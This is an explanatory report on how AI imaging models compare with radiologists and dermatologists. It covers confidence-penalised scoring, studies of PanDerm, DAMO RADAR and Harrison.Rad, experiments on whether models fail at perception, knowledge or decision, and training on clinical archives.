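Suppose a scan shows appendicitis. The test has 2,000 points for 200 cases, so a fully confident answer of "appendicitis" should earn ten points. A fully confident answer of "Crohn's disease" loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero. On a test that counts only correct answers, "Crohn's disease" and "I don't know" would score the same, so a reader with no idea should always guess.

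The next table extends this to 200 cases. The models are invented, and each one either answers with full confidence or declines to answer, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, answering everything | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 200 |
| Model A, declining its 60 weakest cases | 90 | 50 | 60 | 45% | 400 |
| Model B | 80 | 10 | 110 | 40% | 700 |

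Model A has the same medical knowledge in both rows, but it doubles its points by declining to answer 60 cases, of which it would have got 20 right and 40 wrong. Model B names the fewest diseases correctly but has by far the most points, because the answers it does give are nearly always right.

This is why the two measures rank models differently. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy in RadLE 2.0, close to that of the radiologists, but Claude Fable 5 had the most points. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first on a third measure, how well a model hands uncertain cases to a human. The lab's researchers say that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. The problem was worst among open-weight models and those trained for medicine, which attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

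Claude Fable 5 could have closed the radiologists' 231-point lead by turning 12 fully confident mistakes into fully confident correct answers, or by declining to answer 24 cases that it had confidently got wrong.

The penalty for a wrong answer is mild by clinical standards. A wrong answer loses only as many points as a right one gains, so a fully confident answer raises the expected score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Few hospitals would want a model to give a diagnosis that is only slightly more likely than not. If a wrong answer lost three times as many points as a right one gained, Model B would still have 500 points, but Model A would score −600 even after declining its weakest cases. A harsher penalty might widen the radiologists' lead or change the order of the models.

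Some human readers could also do badly under the same scoring. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (גואטה, 2026) describes research by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals got only about 37% of difficult X-rays right while remaining very confident. At that accuracy, anyone who answered 200 such cases with full confidence would score about −520. The panel's lead in RadLE 2.0 therefore shows that those radiologists judged their own limits better than the models did, but other professionals might not.

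### How much of the narrowing is progress?

Gemini 3 Pro was at least 26 points behind the radiologists in the first version of RadLE, but its accuracy was close to theirs in the second. The model was the same both times, so unless Google changed it substantially without renaming it, the gap narrowed for a reason other than progress in the model.

The new cases may be harder for radiologists, or the new panel may be weaker. The option to decline could also have lowered the radiologists' accuracy. In the first version, guessing carried no penalty, and some of their guesses must have been right. In the second, a radiologist who says "I don't know" gives up the chance of a lucky guess, while a model that answers everything still benefits from its own. Radiologists who were fully confident on every case and right 83% of the time would have scored 1,320 points, a third more than the panel did,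 so something changed between the two versions.

The original 50 cases give better evidence of progress because only the model changed. Gemini's score rose from 29% to between 51% and 57%, and variation between runs, which was at most eight points in the later test, is far too small to explain that rise. Nobody has published a score on those 50 cases for any model newer than Gemini 3 Pro, so the evidence for this trend covers only a few months of 2025.

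### PanDerm and 652 physicians

Most comparisons include only a handful of doctors, which makes it hard to say what level of experience a model has reached. A study by Anriot and colleagues in *JAMA Dermatology* (July 2026) included 652 physicians. They assessed cases from a set of 1,117 skin lesions between March 2023 and August 2025, according to The ASCO Post. Each case had the patient's details, the lesion's history, at least one ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image. The researchers chose to include rare and difficult lesions, as well as poor-quality pictures because clinics have to work with those too.

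The task was to assign each lesion to one of nine diagnostic categories. The researchers tested PanDerm, a single-specialty model from 2024, both with the dermoscopic image alone and with the photographs and patient details added. They also tested an older image-recognition network.

| | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years of dermoscopy experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
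| PanDerm, with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| Older network | 56.7% |

PanDerm was more accurate than physicians with less than three years of experience, matched those with three to ten, and was significantly less accurate than those with more than ten. The older network was less accurate than the least experienced group. The gap with the most experienced group shrank from 17.5 points for the older network to 2 for PanDerm.

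PanDerm lost six points when it received the additional photographs and patient details, although a dermatologist would expect to benefit from knowing the patient's age and whether the lesion had changed. This suggests that the model had not learned to combine the different sources well, and that a model with more inputs is not necessarily better.

### Better at spotting cancer than at naming the lesion

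PanDerm did much better than the physicians when the task was only to tell benign lesions from malignant ones, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 against their 0.65. This is consistent with its much higher specificity (94% against 65%).

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so we can work out the sensitivities. If all the numbers refer to the same cutoff, PanDerm's sensitivity was 2 × 0.82 − 0.94, or 70%, and the physicians' was 2 × 0.65 − 0.65, or 65%. Most of PanDerm's lead therefore came from raising fewer false alarms, and it would still miss about 30 of every 100 cancers.

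Its lead disappears on the nine-way task because the two tasks count different mistakes. Take two invented readers who each judge 100 lesions:

| | Wrong category | Of these, benign confused with malignant | Correct category | Correct on benign or malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 28 | 8 | 72% | 92% |
| Reader 2 | 26 | 18 | 74% | 82% |

Reader 2 names more lesions correctly, but more of the mistakes are between benign and malignant lesions. Reader 1 mostly confuses one benign lesion with another, or one cancer with another, and those errors don't count when the only two answers are benign and malignant.

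Caution may account for some of the physicians' false alarms. A doctor who fears missing a melanoma will call a doubtful mole malignant, and a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary biopsy. But caution can't explain the whole gap, because PanDerm also had a higher AUC (0.91, against 0.78 for the physicians' combined judgment), and AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff.

The physicians' figures are also averages across all experience levels, including beginners. The experts among them caught more of the cancers than PanDerm did.

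None of these results carry over to general-purpose models. In Lynch's skin-lesion test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did worse than a network from 2015. But that test used different lesions and categories from Anriot's study, so we can't use the older network in Anriot's study to conclude that the new models would do worse than the beginners.

### DAMO RADAR on abdominal scans

The best evidence that a model can overtake specialists comes from DAMO RADAR, a model described in *Science* on September 18, 2026. Alibaba's DAMO Academy developed it with a hospital at Zhejiang University and other institutions to read contrast-enhanced abdominal CT scans. These scans are among the hardest to read in radiology because one examination can contain hundreds of slices, the organs overlap, many tissues have similar densities, and signs of disease may be faint.

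RADAR's developers trained it on scans and the reports that radiologists had written about them. Models trained this way usually learn to match a whole image with a whole text, which works poorly for CT because a small tumor takes up very little of the scan (赵 and 张, 2026, *一次识别146种病症！湖畔实验室登上《科学》，研发专家级通用医疗影像模型*). RADAR instead identifies the organs first, then learns to connect each one with the part of the report that describes it. It matches the sentence about the pancreas with the pancreas, for example, so normal tissue elsewhere interferes less, and no radiologist has to outline the tumors by hand.

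RADAR's developers evaluated it on 146 conditions in 18 organs. Its average AUC was 0.913 across nearly 40,000 examinations from real practice. They also gave scans from 300 patients to 11 senior and 15 junior radiologists from 14 institutions. RADAR had a better average result than 23 of the 26, including all the juniors, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). The three who did slightly better than the model were all senior.

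RADAR's result is much stronger than any general-purpose model's in RadLE. RADAR works from the full scan rather than one chosen image, and it was compared with far more radiologists. It also covers a wide range of diseases, so the usual objection that medical AI succeeds only at one narrow task applies less.

But an average over 146 conditions can hide serious weaknesses. With 300 patients, many conditions can have appeared only a few times, and a radiologist who does worse on average may still be better at finding the cancer that matters most. The AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms the model would raise. At 95% specificity for each condition, it would give a healthy patient about seven false findings on average (146 × 0.05). The developers would have to set much stricter cutoffs, which would miss more disease.

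The radiologists also had less information than they would in practice, where they would know the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results. These often distinguish diagnoses that look alike on a scan.

In their liver-tumor test, Yamagishi and colleagues trained their own classifier on RADAR's image features. It still ranked cases well at another hospital, but its cutoff didn't carry over, which gives some reason for caution. Because the classifier was their own, its errors don't show how RADAR performs when used as its developers intended. The developers have released the code and the model, so other hospitals can test RADAR on their own patients.

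### Radiologists with RADAR's help

In another test, the radiologists read scans with RADAR's suggestions. Their sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time per case fell by 30.7%. In some of the tests, junior radiologists with the model's help caught more disease than senior ones did.

The gain in speed is encouraging, since checking a second opinion could have slowed the radiologists down. Sensitivity is harder to interpret on its own, because a radiologist who accepts every suggestion will catch more disease but also report more disease that isn't there. The change in specificity therefore matters just as much.

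The juniors, who gain most from the model's good suggestions, may also be the least able to recognize its bad ones. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a chest imaging study, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, in which readers with more expertise accepted fewer incorrect suggestions from a language model. Well-argued explanations made readers more likely to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong. RADAR is a different kind of system, but it could have a similar problem.

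Xiao Wenbo, head of radiology at the partner hospital, told 赵 and 张 that the model can support doctors "like navigation". The hospital helped develop the model, so his assessment is not independent.

### Mock exams for radiologists

To become radiologists in Britain, doctors must pass the exams for Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR). Unlike a licensing exam, the final part requires candidates to interpret images, which makes it a more relevant test of specialist skill.

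Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, describe a single-specialty model that writes reports on X-rays and mammograms. They tested it and several other systems on a simulation of the exam's short cases. They set the pass mark by the Angoff method, in which experts estimate how likely a barely competent candidate would be to get each item right. Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed, and every other system, including the general-purpose models, failed.

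In 2024, the company reported a similar result for the model's predecessor, Harrison.Rad 1, which scored 51.4 out of 60 in a simulation of the exam's rapid-reporting part. Every other model scored below half. Between 40% and 59% of human candidates pass that part on their first attempt.

Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, ran both of these tests itself. Independent tests exist only for the older model, Harrison.Rad 1. In a study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, radiologists from three institutions compared reports by different models, and each radiologist chose Harrison.Rad 1's reports most often. Its reports contained invented findings in 5.7% of cases, compared with 10.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5.

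In a second outside evaluation, run by the American College of Radiology and the Mass General Brigham hospital group, participants rated 65.4% of the model's reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports. A model can therefore do very well on a mock exam for new specialists and still write worse reports than practicing specialists do. This may be partly because passing the exam is a minimum standard, and radiologists keep improving for years afterwards. A report also has to be right about everything in the image, whereas an exam question has a limited number of expected findings.

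### Which model, and which doctor?

These results conflict only if we treat "AI" and "specialists" as single groups. The next table breaks both groups down, with gaps in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

| Model | Kind | Against less experienced doctors | Against more experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, first RadLE | General-purpose | Between 5 behind and 12 ahead of trainees | 26 to 32 behind |
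| Claude Fable 5, RadLE 2.0 | General-purpose | Not compared | 231 points behind, out of 2,000 |
| PanDerm, nine categories | Single-specialty | 13 ahead of those with under a year | 2 behind those with over ten years |
| DAMO RADAR, average result | Single-specialty | Ahead of all 15 juniors | Ahead of 8 of 11 seniors |
| Harrison.Rad 1, acceptable reports | Single-specialty | Not compared | 14 behind |

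General-purpose models had reached roughly the level of radiology trainees by the end of 2025. By mid-2026, they identified diseases about as often as a panel of radiologists on one set of hard cases, but they were worse at recognizing which cases they couldn't diagnose. That may be good enough for a doctor who wants a list of possibilities, but it is a serious weakness when nobody will check the answer, as when a patient at home uploads a scan to a chatbot.

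None of the results above shows a broad medical model matching specialists. In RadLE 2.0, the models trained for medicine trailed the radiologists by more than the leading general-purpose models did.

How single-specialty models compare with doctors at diagnosis depends mostly on the doctor's experience. In Anriot's study, 15 points separated the beginners from the most experienced physicians. PanDerm would probably improve on the diagnoses of a physician new to the dermatoscope, but it might add little for one who had used it for a decade. RADAR did better than even most of the senior radiologists.

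RADAR and PanDerm were given different tasks, so their results don't show that RADAR is a better diagnostician or that a radiologist's job is easier to automate than a dermatologist's. RADAR had to decide whether each condition on a fixed list of 146 was present, while PanDerm had to choose one category for each lesion. The RadLE models had to produce a diagnosis without a list, and they might score considerably better if they could choose from RADAR's.

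## Why do models fail: seeing, knowing or deciding?

To refer Mrs. Webb correctly, a model has to find the fluid in her scan, recognize it as a sign of active wet AMD, and apply the rule that such patients need an appointment within two weeks. If it doesn't refer her, the failure may be in seeing, knowing or deciding, and the remedy depends on which. A model that overlooks the fluid needs a better vision encoder or more training on scans. If it finds the fluid but doesn't connect it with wet AMD, a paragraph of guidelines might be enough. If it breaks a rule in its prompt, the hospital could use a short program for that step.

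Most of the evidence on general-purpose models up to early 2026 suggests that they fail at seeing. This evidence is weaker than it first looks because some of the experiments give the model more than the observation it missed. At least one specialist eye model also failed at deciding.

### Supplying one step and testing the rest

To find the faulty step, researchers can do that step for the model and check whether the rest goes well:

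1. Give the model only the scan and score its decision.
2. Give it the correct findings in words and ask for the same decision. A much higher score means that it had trouble seeing.
3. Add the definitions and rules to the prompt. If that raises the score, it had trouble knowing.
4. Compare the model's own description of the scan with its decision. If the description is right and the rules were in the prompt, it had trouble deciding.

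Computer scientists call a supplied correct answer an "oracle". The result also depends on how easy it is to guess. Let *s* be the chance that a model reads the findings correctly, *d* the chance that it answers correctly when it has the right findings, and *g* the chance that it answers correctly despite misreading them. Then:

Accuracy = *s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

The oracle test measures *d*. To work out *s*, we also need *g*, which few studies report.

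One model can fail at different steps on different questions. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a small general-purpose model on everyday pictures. The model needed a more detailed image to name the color of a swim ring, and step-by-step reasoning to work out the perimeter of a shape. To count a pig's legs in a doctored picture, it had to locate them first.

### What the oracle supplies in ABRA

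Maksudov, Curran and colleagues (2026), in *ABRA*, had ten models operate the kind of image viewer that radiologists use. Each model could scroll through slices, adjust the contrast, draw outlines and submit reports. Some tasks came in two versions, one in which the model had to read the scan and one in which a simulated detector gave it the findings. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| | Breast report, findings supplied | Breast report, from the scan | Lung nodule outline, supplied | Lung nodule outline, from the scan |
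|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

The breast results don't show that models can interpret findings they fail to see, because the detector gives them the reference answers. It returns which breast is affected, how many lesions there are, whether they take up contrast dye, which part of the breast they are in, and the BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast finding is. The model only has to submit these values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied all the fields correctly in all 50 cases, which shows that they can operate the software but not that they could work out a category from a description.

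Gemini 3 Pro sometimes failed even to copy the answers. It requested them in every case but submitted no report in 42% of cases, which scored zero. Every report it submitted was correct, so its score of 0.58 reflects how often it submitted a report, not its medical ability.

The scores from the scan are also hard to interpret, because they average all five fields and give half marks for a category that is one step off. A model that correctly reports that dye uptake is present, misses the category by one step and guesses the breast at random would average about 0.43, even if it scored zero on the other two fields.

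If guessing would score 0.4, the formula implies that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.64, read about 40% of the scans correctly, since (0.64 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) is 0.4. GPT-5.4's score of 0.32 would then be worse than guessing, perhaps because it sometimes failed to submit a report. If guessing would score 0, the formula implies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 64% of the scans correctly.

The nodule results are better evidence because a model is unlikely to outline a small nodule by luck. In 129 of the 151 tasks, the instructions specified the slice to look at. On those slices, the typical nodule was about 12 pixels across, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically centered its outline 116 pixels away from the nodule. Two-thirds of its circles had the same radius, which suggests that it used a default size.

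A model might notice a nodule and still be bad at converting its position into coordinates, a skill that a written report doesn't require. But models also failed to find new lesions when comparing two chest scans taken at different times. On the 90 pairs with a single new lesion, none of the ten models marked it correctly, and their typical errors ranged from 13 to 18 centimeters, which is too large to be explained by imprecise coordinates alone.

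Maksudov and colleagues conclude that the models are limited more by perception than by tool use. They suggest that a specialized model should supply the findings while a language model runs the workflow. Their results support this division of labor, but the study didn't test whether the language model would interpret those findings correctly.

### Where models stop on chest X-rays

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *CheXpercept*, break seeing down further. They tested 14 models on 2,100 chest X-rays and seven kinds of abnormality, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. The questions come in up to four stages:

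1. **Detection:** Is the abnormality visible?
2. **Checking an outline:** Does the outline drawn around it need major revision?
3. **Correcting the outline:** At which of up to eight colored points should the outline move outward, and at which should it move inward? Which of four redrawn outlines is best?
4. **Description:** With the correct outline drawn on the X-ray, how widely has the abnormality spread, which of 20 lung regions does it affect, how severe is it, and which side is worse?

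Choi and colleagues scored the stages in two ways. In end-to-end scoring, a mistake at one stage counted as a failure at every later stage. In corrected scoring, they replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the right one before asking the next question. The first four columns below use corrected scoring, and all figures are percentages.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 4, end to end |
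|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 57.1 | 10.9 | 35.3 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 | 31.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 92.2 | 50.6 | 2.9 | 16.0 | 7.3 |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 91.4 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 76.8 | 50.9 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

The first-stage scores are less impressive than they look, because two-thirds of the X-rays show the abnormality and always answering yes would score 67%. The best models still clearly have some ability to detect abnormalities. At the second stage, guessing would score 50%, and no model scored above 57.1%. Models that can usually detect pneumonia are therefore little better than chance at judging whether an outline fits it.

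Scores drop at the last two stages partly because a model must answer every question in a stage correctly to pass it. On the four descriptive questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75%, 57%, 80% and 88%. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right 30% of the time, close to its actual score of 35.3%.

GPT-5.4 picked the best of four redrawn outlines 69.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. It was much worse at identifying where an outline needed to expand, scoring 22.1%.

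The broad medical models were no better at visual perception than the general-purpose ones. Hulu-Med-32B nearly matched the best model at detection, but at the last stage it did worse than every general-purpose model in the study. Choi and colleagues suspect that training on medical text weakened the models' visual skills.

No doctors took this test, so we can't tell how far the models are from specialists. A program distorted the outlines for the second stage, and radiologists might disagree about which ones need "major" revision. The test also covers only seeing, so it can't show whether the models would know what to do with a correct reading.

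### Finding the signs of AMD without finding the stage

The AMD study by Holland and colleagues complicates the visual explanation. They asked GPT-4o and RetinaVLM-Specialist whether each of ten signs was present in 396 OCT scans. The signs included drusen, two kinds of fluid, scar-like bright material, and hypertransmission, the extra light that passes through when the pigment layer has died. The two models did about equally well overall, but GPT-4o's staging score was about half of RetinaVLM-Specialist's.

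There are two reasons to doubt that GPT-4o fails because it doesn't know what the signs mean, although that would seem to be the cause if it sees them as well as the specialist model does.

First, a model can score well overall and still fail on the signs that matter most. In its written reports, GPT-4o always missed hypertransmission and the bright material, and it often reported fluid that wasn't there. These three signs define the late stages. In the ten-sign test, it could have made up for these errors by doing well on signs that matter less for staging.

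Chest X-rays are a clearer example of how averages mislead. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma correctly answered 70% of yes-or-no questions about seven findings. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, it caught 95% of cases but wrongly flagged 68% of the X-rays without it.

Second, the prompt in the ten-sign test named a sign and asked whether "potentially any amount" of it was present. A model writing a report gets no such cue, so GPT-4o may have recognized some signs in the test that it would not have checked for in a report.

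The labels were also less reliable than those for staging, because only one junior ophthalmologist labeled each scan. The sign was absent in 78% of the answers, so two models could have similar overall scores even if one missed many more signs than the other.

GPT-4o also had the textbook knowledge, since it could explain the differences between the stages in words. Holland and colleagues still blame a lack of specialist knowledge, by which they mean experience of what the signs look like in real scans. A medical student can likewise recite the definition of hypertransmission but fail to recognize it. This problem lies between seeing and knowing, and adding more text to the prompt might not fix it.

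### When the eye model's problem was deciding

RetinaVLM's two versions differ only in how much training the connector received, and the extra training roughly doubled the staging score. The base version therefore staged poorly even though its vision encoder must already have captured much of the information it needed.

The encoder limits how well RetinaVLM-Specialist detects small signs. The model detected about 80% of large fluid pockets but did worse on small ones and on the 30-micrometer bright specks. It halves the resolution of each scan, so each pixel covers about 7 by 23 micrometers and such a speck is about four pixels high and barely more than one pixel wide. Holland and colleagues say the model needs a stronger encoder to detect these signs.

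But most of the model's referral mistakes came from deciding rather than seeing. In these cases, it described the scan accurately and then broke the hospital's rules. The prompt asked what the model's own description implied for the patient, so it only had to compare that description with the rules.

RetinaVLM's language model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A larger model might follow the same rules much better, though nobody seems to have tried swapping one in.

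Another small model had trouble using knowledge that was available to it, so better vision alone wouldn't be enough for a model like this. *DeepTumorVQA* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 10,000 questions about CT scans, in an oracle mode where it could call tools to outline organs and measure them. It still failed about half the questions. Every type of medical reasoning question required it to look up diagnostic criteria, but lookups made up only 1.3% of its tool calls. In some cases, it took all the necessary measurements and then kept measuring.

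### How radiologists classified GPT-5's mistakes

Benchmark scores don't show what a mistake looks like. For the first RadLE test, Datta and colleagues also read the reasoning that models produced on the way to their answers. With help from cognitive psychologists, they sorted the errors into three main kinds. These examples are all from GPT-5:

| Kind of error | What the image showed | What GPT-5 did |
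|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | A ureterocele, in which the lower end of the tube from the kidney balloons into the bladder | Overlooked it, reported cysts in normal-looking kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
| Interpretive | A dislocated joint between the collarbone and the shoulder blade | Noticed that the collarbone was raised, but diagnosed a dislocation of the main shoulder joint |
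| Communication | An abnormal chest X-ray | Described a slender heart and signs of overinflated lungs, then called the X-ray normal |

Perceptual errors correspond to seeing, and interpretive errors mostly to knowing. The communication error resembles RetinaVLM's referral mistakes, because the conclusion contradicts the description.

The researchers also list four biases that can contribute to any of these errors. Two of them are anchoring, where a model returns to its first idea despite contrary evidence, and framing, where the wording of the prompt steers the answer. In one case, GPT-5 found two abnormal connections between bones in a foot but named only one, probably because the prompt demanded a single diagnosis, so the mistake may be due as much to the test as to the model.

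Datta and colleagues say that perceptual errors, especially missed findings, were common, but they don't count them. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. If GPT-5 reports cysts that aren't in the image, it may have misread the image, or it may have chosen polycystic kidney disease first and added the cysts to match.

In *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), a second language model checked GPT-5's reasoning and judged 592 of 3,903 steps to be wrong in the cases GPT-5 answered correctly. Of these wrong steps, 63% involved misreading an image, 28% faulty reasoning and 15% faulty medical knowledge, with some steps in more than one group. Among another 917 wrong steps, apparently from the cases GPT-5 answered incorrectly, the shares for reasoning and knowledge were higher, at 45% and 30%. Misreading images may therefore account for a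 smaller share of the errors that lead GPT-5 to a wrong answer, although an early misreading could also cause faulty reasoning later on.

### Which cause fits which model?

General-purpose models don't seem to fail mainly at deciding, because more reasoning doesn't reliably help them. GPT-5's score on RadLE rose only from 25% to 26% when it reasoned for about six times as long. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning often made models less accurate on medical images than answering directly, and attributes this to trouble perceiving subtle signs. Models depend less on the image for medical knowledge than for perception or for linking the evidence to the answer. When *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced images with blank ones, scores for medical knowledge fell by 19% to 26%, while scores for the other two fell by 32% to 76%.

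Together with the nodule and X-ray results, this makes seeing the most likely main weakness of general-purpose models up to early 2026. They often detect that something is wrong but can't locate it, judge its extent or identify the sign that determines the stage. GPT-4o fits this pattern on AMD, though it may also have failed to use some signs it could see. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, haven't been evaluated on these tests. Their weak results on skin lesions are consistent with poor vision but don't prove it, because that study didn't also test them with the findings described in words.

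Broad medical models have the same weakness, and have it more severely on the harder X-ray questions. RetinaVLM-Specialist, by contrast, detects large signs fairly well and has learned how they relate to the stages. Its remaining problems are detecting small signs and following some rules.

Two inexpensive experiments could settle the question for AMD, because ophthalmologists have already labeled scans with both signs and stages. Researchers could give a model the ophthalmologists' list of signs for each scan and ask it for the stage. They could also have a simple program apply the staging rules to the model's answers about the signs. If the program staged the scans much better than the model, the model had identified the signs well enough but failed to use them to determine the stage. If the program did just as badly, the model's answers about the signs were probably the problem.

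## Does training on specialist data close the gap?

Training on specialist data can close much of the gap, most clearly when the model learns from the kind of scans it will have to read, paired with specialists' conclusions about them. Training on medical text and published medical images helps less, and the advantage over a general-purpose model often disappears once researchers train that model on the task itself.

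"Medical data" can mean any of these:

| Kind of data | Typical source | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical text | Textbooks, papers, exam questions | What the signs of a disease mean |
| Public medical images | Figures and captions in papers, social media posts | What typical examples look like |
| Clinical data with expert labels or reports | Hospital archives | What specialists concluded about real patients' scans |

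GPT-4o could explain the stages of AMD but couldn't tell them apart in scans, so knowledge from text wasn't enough. Training on public images doesn't guarantee success either. LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo learned from published figures that included some OCT scans, and both could identify a scan as OCT. Yet they staged AMD less accurately than a model that always named the most common stage.

Researchers draw different conclusions from results like these. Some expect general-purpose models to close the gap as they grow, with a little tuning for each task, and Zhong and colleagues lean this way. Others, including Holland and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, think medical AI needs clinical data that the public internet doesn't contain. They disagree about whether a model can learn from public sources what specialists learn from experience, or whether that knowledge exists mainly in hospital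 archives and doctors' memories.

### How RetinaVLM was trained

RetinaVLM joins a vision encoder to Llama 3 with a small connector. Holland and colleagues built it in seven steps:

1. They trained the encoder on 41,926 OCT scans from Southampton without labels. It learned to produce similar numbers for two altered copies of the same scan. After this step they froze it, and they never changed Llama 3 at all.
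2. Software sorted the scans into 40 groups of similar appearance. Senior ophthalmologists looked at 20 scans from each group, and if most of them shared a sign, such as large drusen, the whole group got that label.
3. A language model received a table for each scan, with these labels and details such as the patient's age and eyesight, but not the scan itself. It wrote about ten questions and answers per scan, 408,545 in all, mostly about whether a sign was present.
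4. The researchers trained the connector on these pairs. In each round, RetinaVLM received 12 scans with one question each, and the software adjusted the connector to make the written answers more likely. After 100,000 rounds, the result was RetinaVLM-Base.
5. Two ophthalmologists, with three and ten years of experience, wrote detailed reports on 330 of the scans.
6. GPT-4o received each report, along with the team's guidelines on staging and referral. It wrote an average of 216 questions and answers per scan, 71,165 in all. They covered the size, type and position of the signs, how the signs determine the stage, and how urgently a specialist should see the patient.
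7. Another 100,000 rounds of training on these pairs produced RetinaVLM-Specialist.

The second step saved the senior ophthalmologists a lot of time, because they looked at only 800 scans to label nearly 42,000. Some of those labels must be wrong, because a scan could belong to a group without showing the group's shared sign.

GPT-4o helped train a model that later outperformed it. This is less surprising given that GPT-4o only had to rephrase what the ophthalmologists had written and did not have to read any scans.

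### What the 330 reports added

After the first stage of training, RetinaVLM staged AMD about as well as GPT-4o, with an F1 score of 0.33 in the published article and 0.30 in the preprint. The second stage raised that score to 0.63 and the score for urgent referral from 0.26 to 0.67. Nearly all of RetinaVLM's lead over GPT-4o therefore came from the second stage, which used reports on fewer than 1% of the scans.

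Some of the jump must come from learning the tests' categories, rather than from the quality of the reports. The first set of questions was mostly about signs, and only the second covered the six stages and three levels of urgency that the tests used. RetinaVLM-Base often failed to name any stage.

The first stage of training may also have mattered less than its size suggests. The RETFound classifier matched RetinaVLM-Specialist at disease staging without any of the 408,545 questions, so a good encoder and a few hundred expert labels may be enough for that task. However, the classifier did much worse at referral.

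Training on only 330 scans risks memorization. The model saw each one about 3,600 times in the second stage, compared with about 29 times per scan in the first. RetinaVLM-Specialist still did well on new patients, perhaps because the questions varied so much and the connector is small, with about 8 million adjustable numbers, a thousandth as many as Llama 3.

Comparing RetinaVLM-Specialist with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of the specialist training data, because the two models differ in almost every other way too. Holland and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o on their questions. If it then matched RetinaVLM-Specialist, that would suggest it had lacked only the right examples.

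### The price of learning one disease

RetinaVLM-Specialist was trained only on AMD, so it attributes all fluid in the retina to wet AMD. A few test scans showed evidence of diabetic retinopathy or other conditions that can also cause fluid. The model also failed to report likely disease of the retinal blood vessels, although GPT-4o missed those cases too.

The habit does Mrs. Webb no harm. A patient with diabetes might get an urgent appointment, but the referral letter would name the wrong disease.

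The model is also sensitive to how prompts are worded, and the researchers needed extensive trial and error before it reliably answered with one of the options provided. It was trained on images from one type of scanner, so a hospital with different equipment would have to test it again.

Holland and colleagues think the remedy is to extend the training to more diseases, with new material from experts in each. They accept that this would be slow and expensive, but consider it necessary because the data AI developers now use rarely documents routine clinical skills.

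### Learning from a hospital's archive

Hospitals already have millions of expert reports from radiologists' routine work. Zhao and colleagues trained Neuro-VL, a brain-imaging model introduced in November 2026, on 911,506 MRI and CT studies from Michigan Medicine, each with its report.

They first trained the encoder to match each study with its report, using both single sentences, which might describe one small lesion, and the whole summary, which covers everything the radiologist found. They then connected the encoder to Qwen3, a language model about the size of the one in RetinaVLM. They trained the connector alone before training the encoder, connector and language model together.

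GPT-5 models turned the reports into 740,000 training examples. After each round of training, people with expertise in neuroradiology questioned the model to find faults. For example, it sometimes described types of scan it had not received, so the team trained it to begin each answer by listing the available scans. The team later added 230,000 examples that compare two studies of the same patient.

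This took about 2,600 GPU hours, which a well-funded university lab can afford, but the archive is much harder for another team to obtain.

Neuro-VL scored an average of 15.9 percentage points above GPT-5.4 across 17 comparisons, which covered the location, appearance and diagnosis of abnormalities. It led Google's open model Gemma 4 by 16.9 points. Its lead over GPT-5.4 was larger on children's scans from Michigan, where it scored 89.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 61.8%. The lead was smaller for describing what had changed between two imaging studies, where Neuro-VL scored 87.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%.

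### How far to trust the 15.9 points

Zhao and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and six of the 17 comparisons appear to use scans from their own hospital. For these and six others, GPT-5 models generated the questions from radiologists' reports, much as they had generated the training questions. Neuro-VL had therefore already been trained on data from that hospital and on questions in a similar style.

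This can't explain the whole lead. Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 in 16 of the 17 comparisons, so it must have won at least ten of the 11 that used outside data. Even if it had led by 30 points in each of the six Michigan comparisons, its average lead in the other 11 would still be about 8 points, since (17 × 15.9 − 6 × 30)/11 is 8.2.

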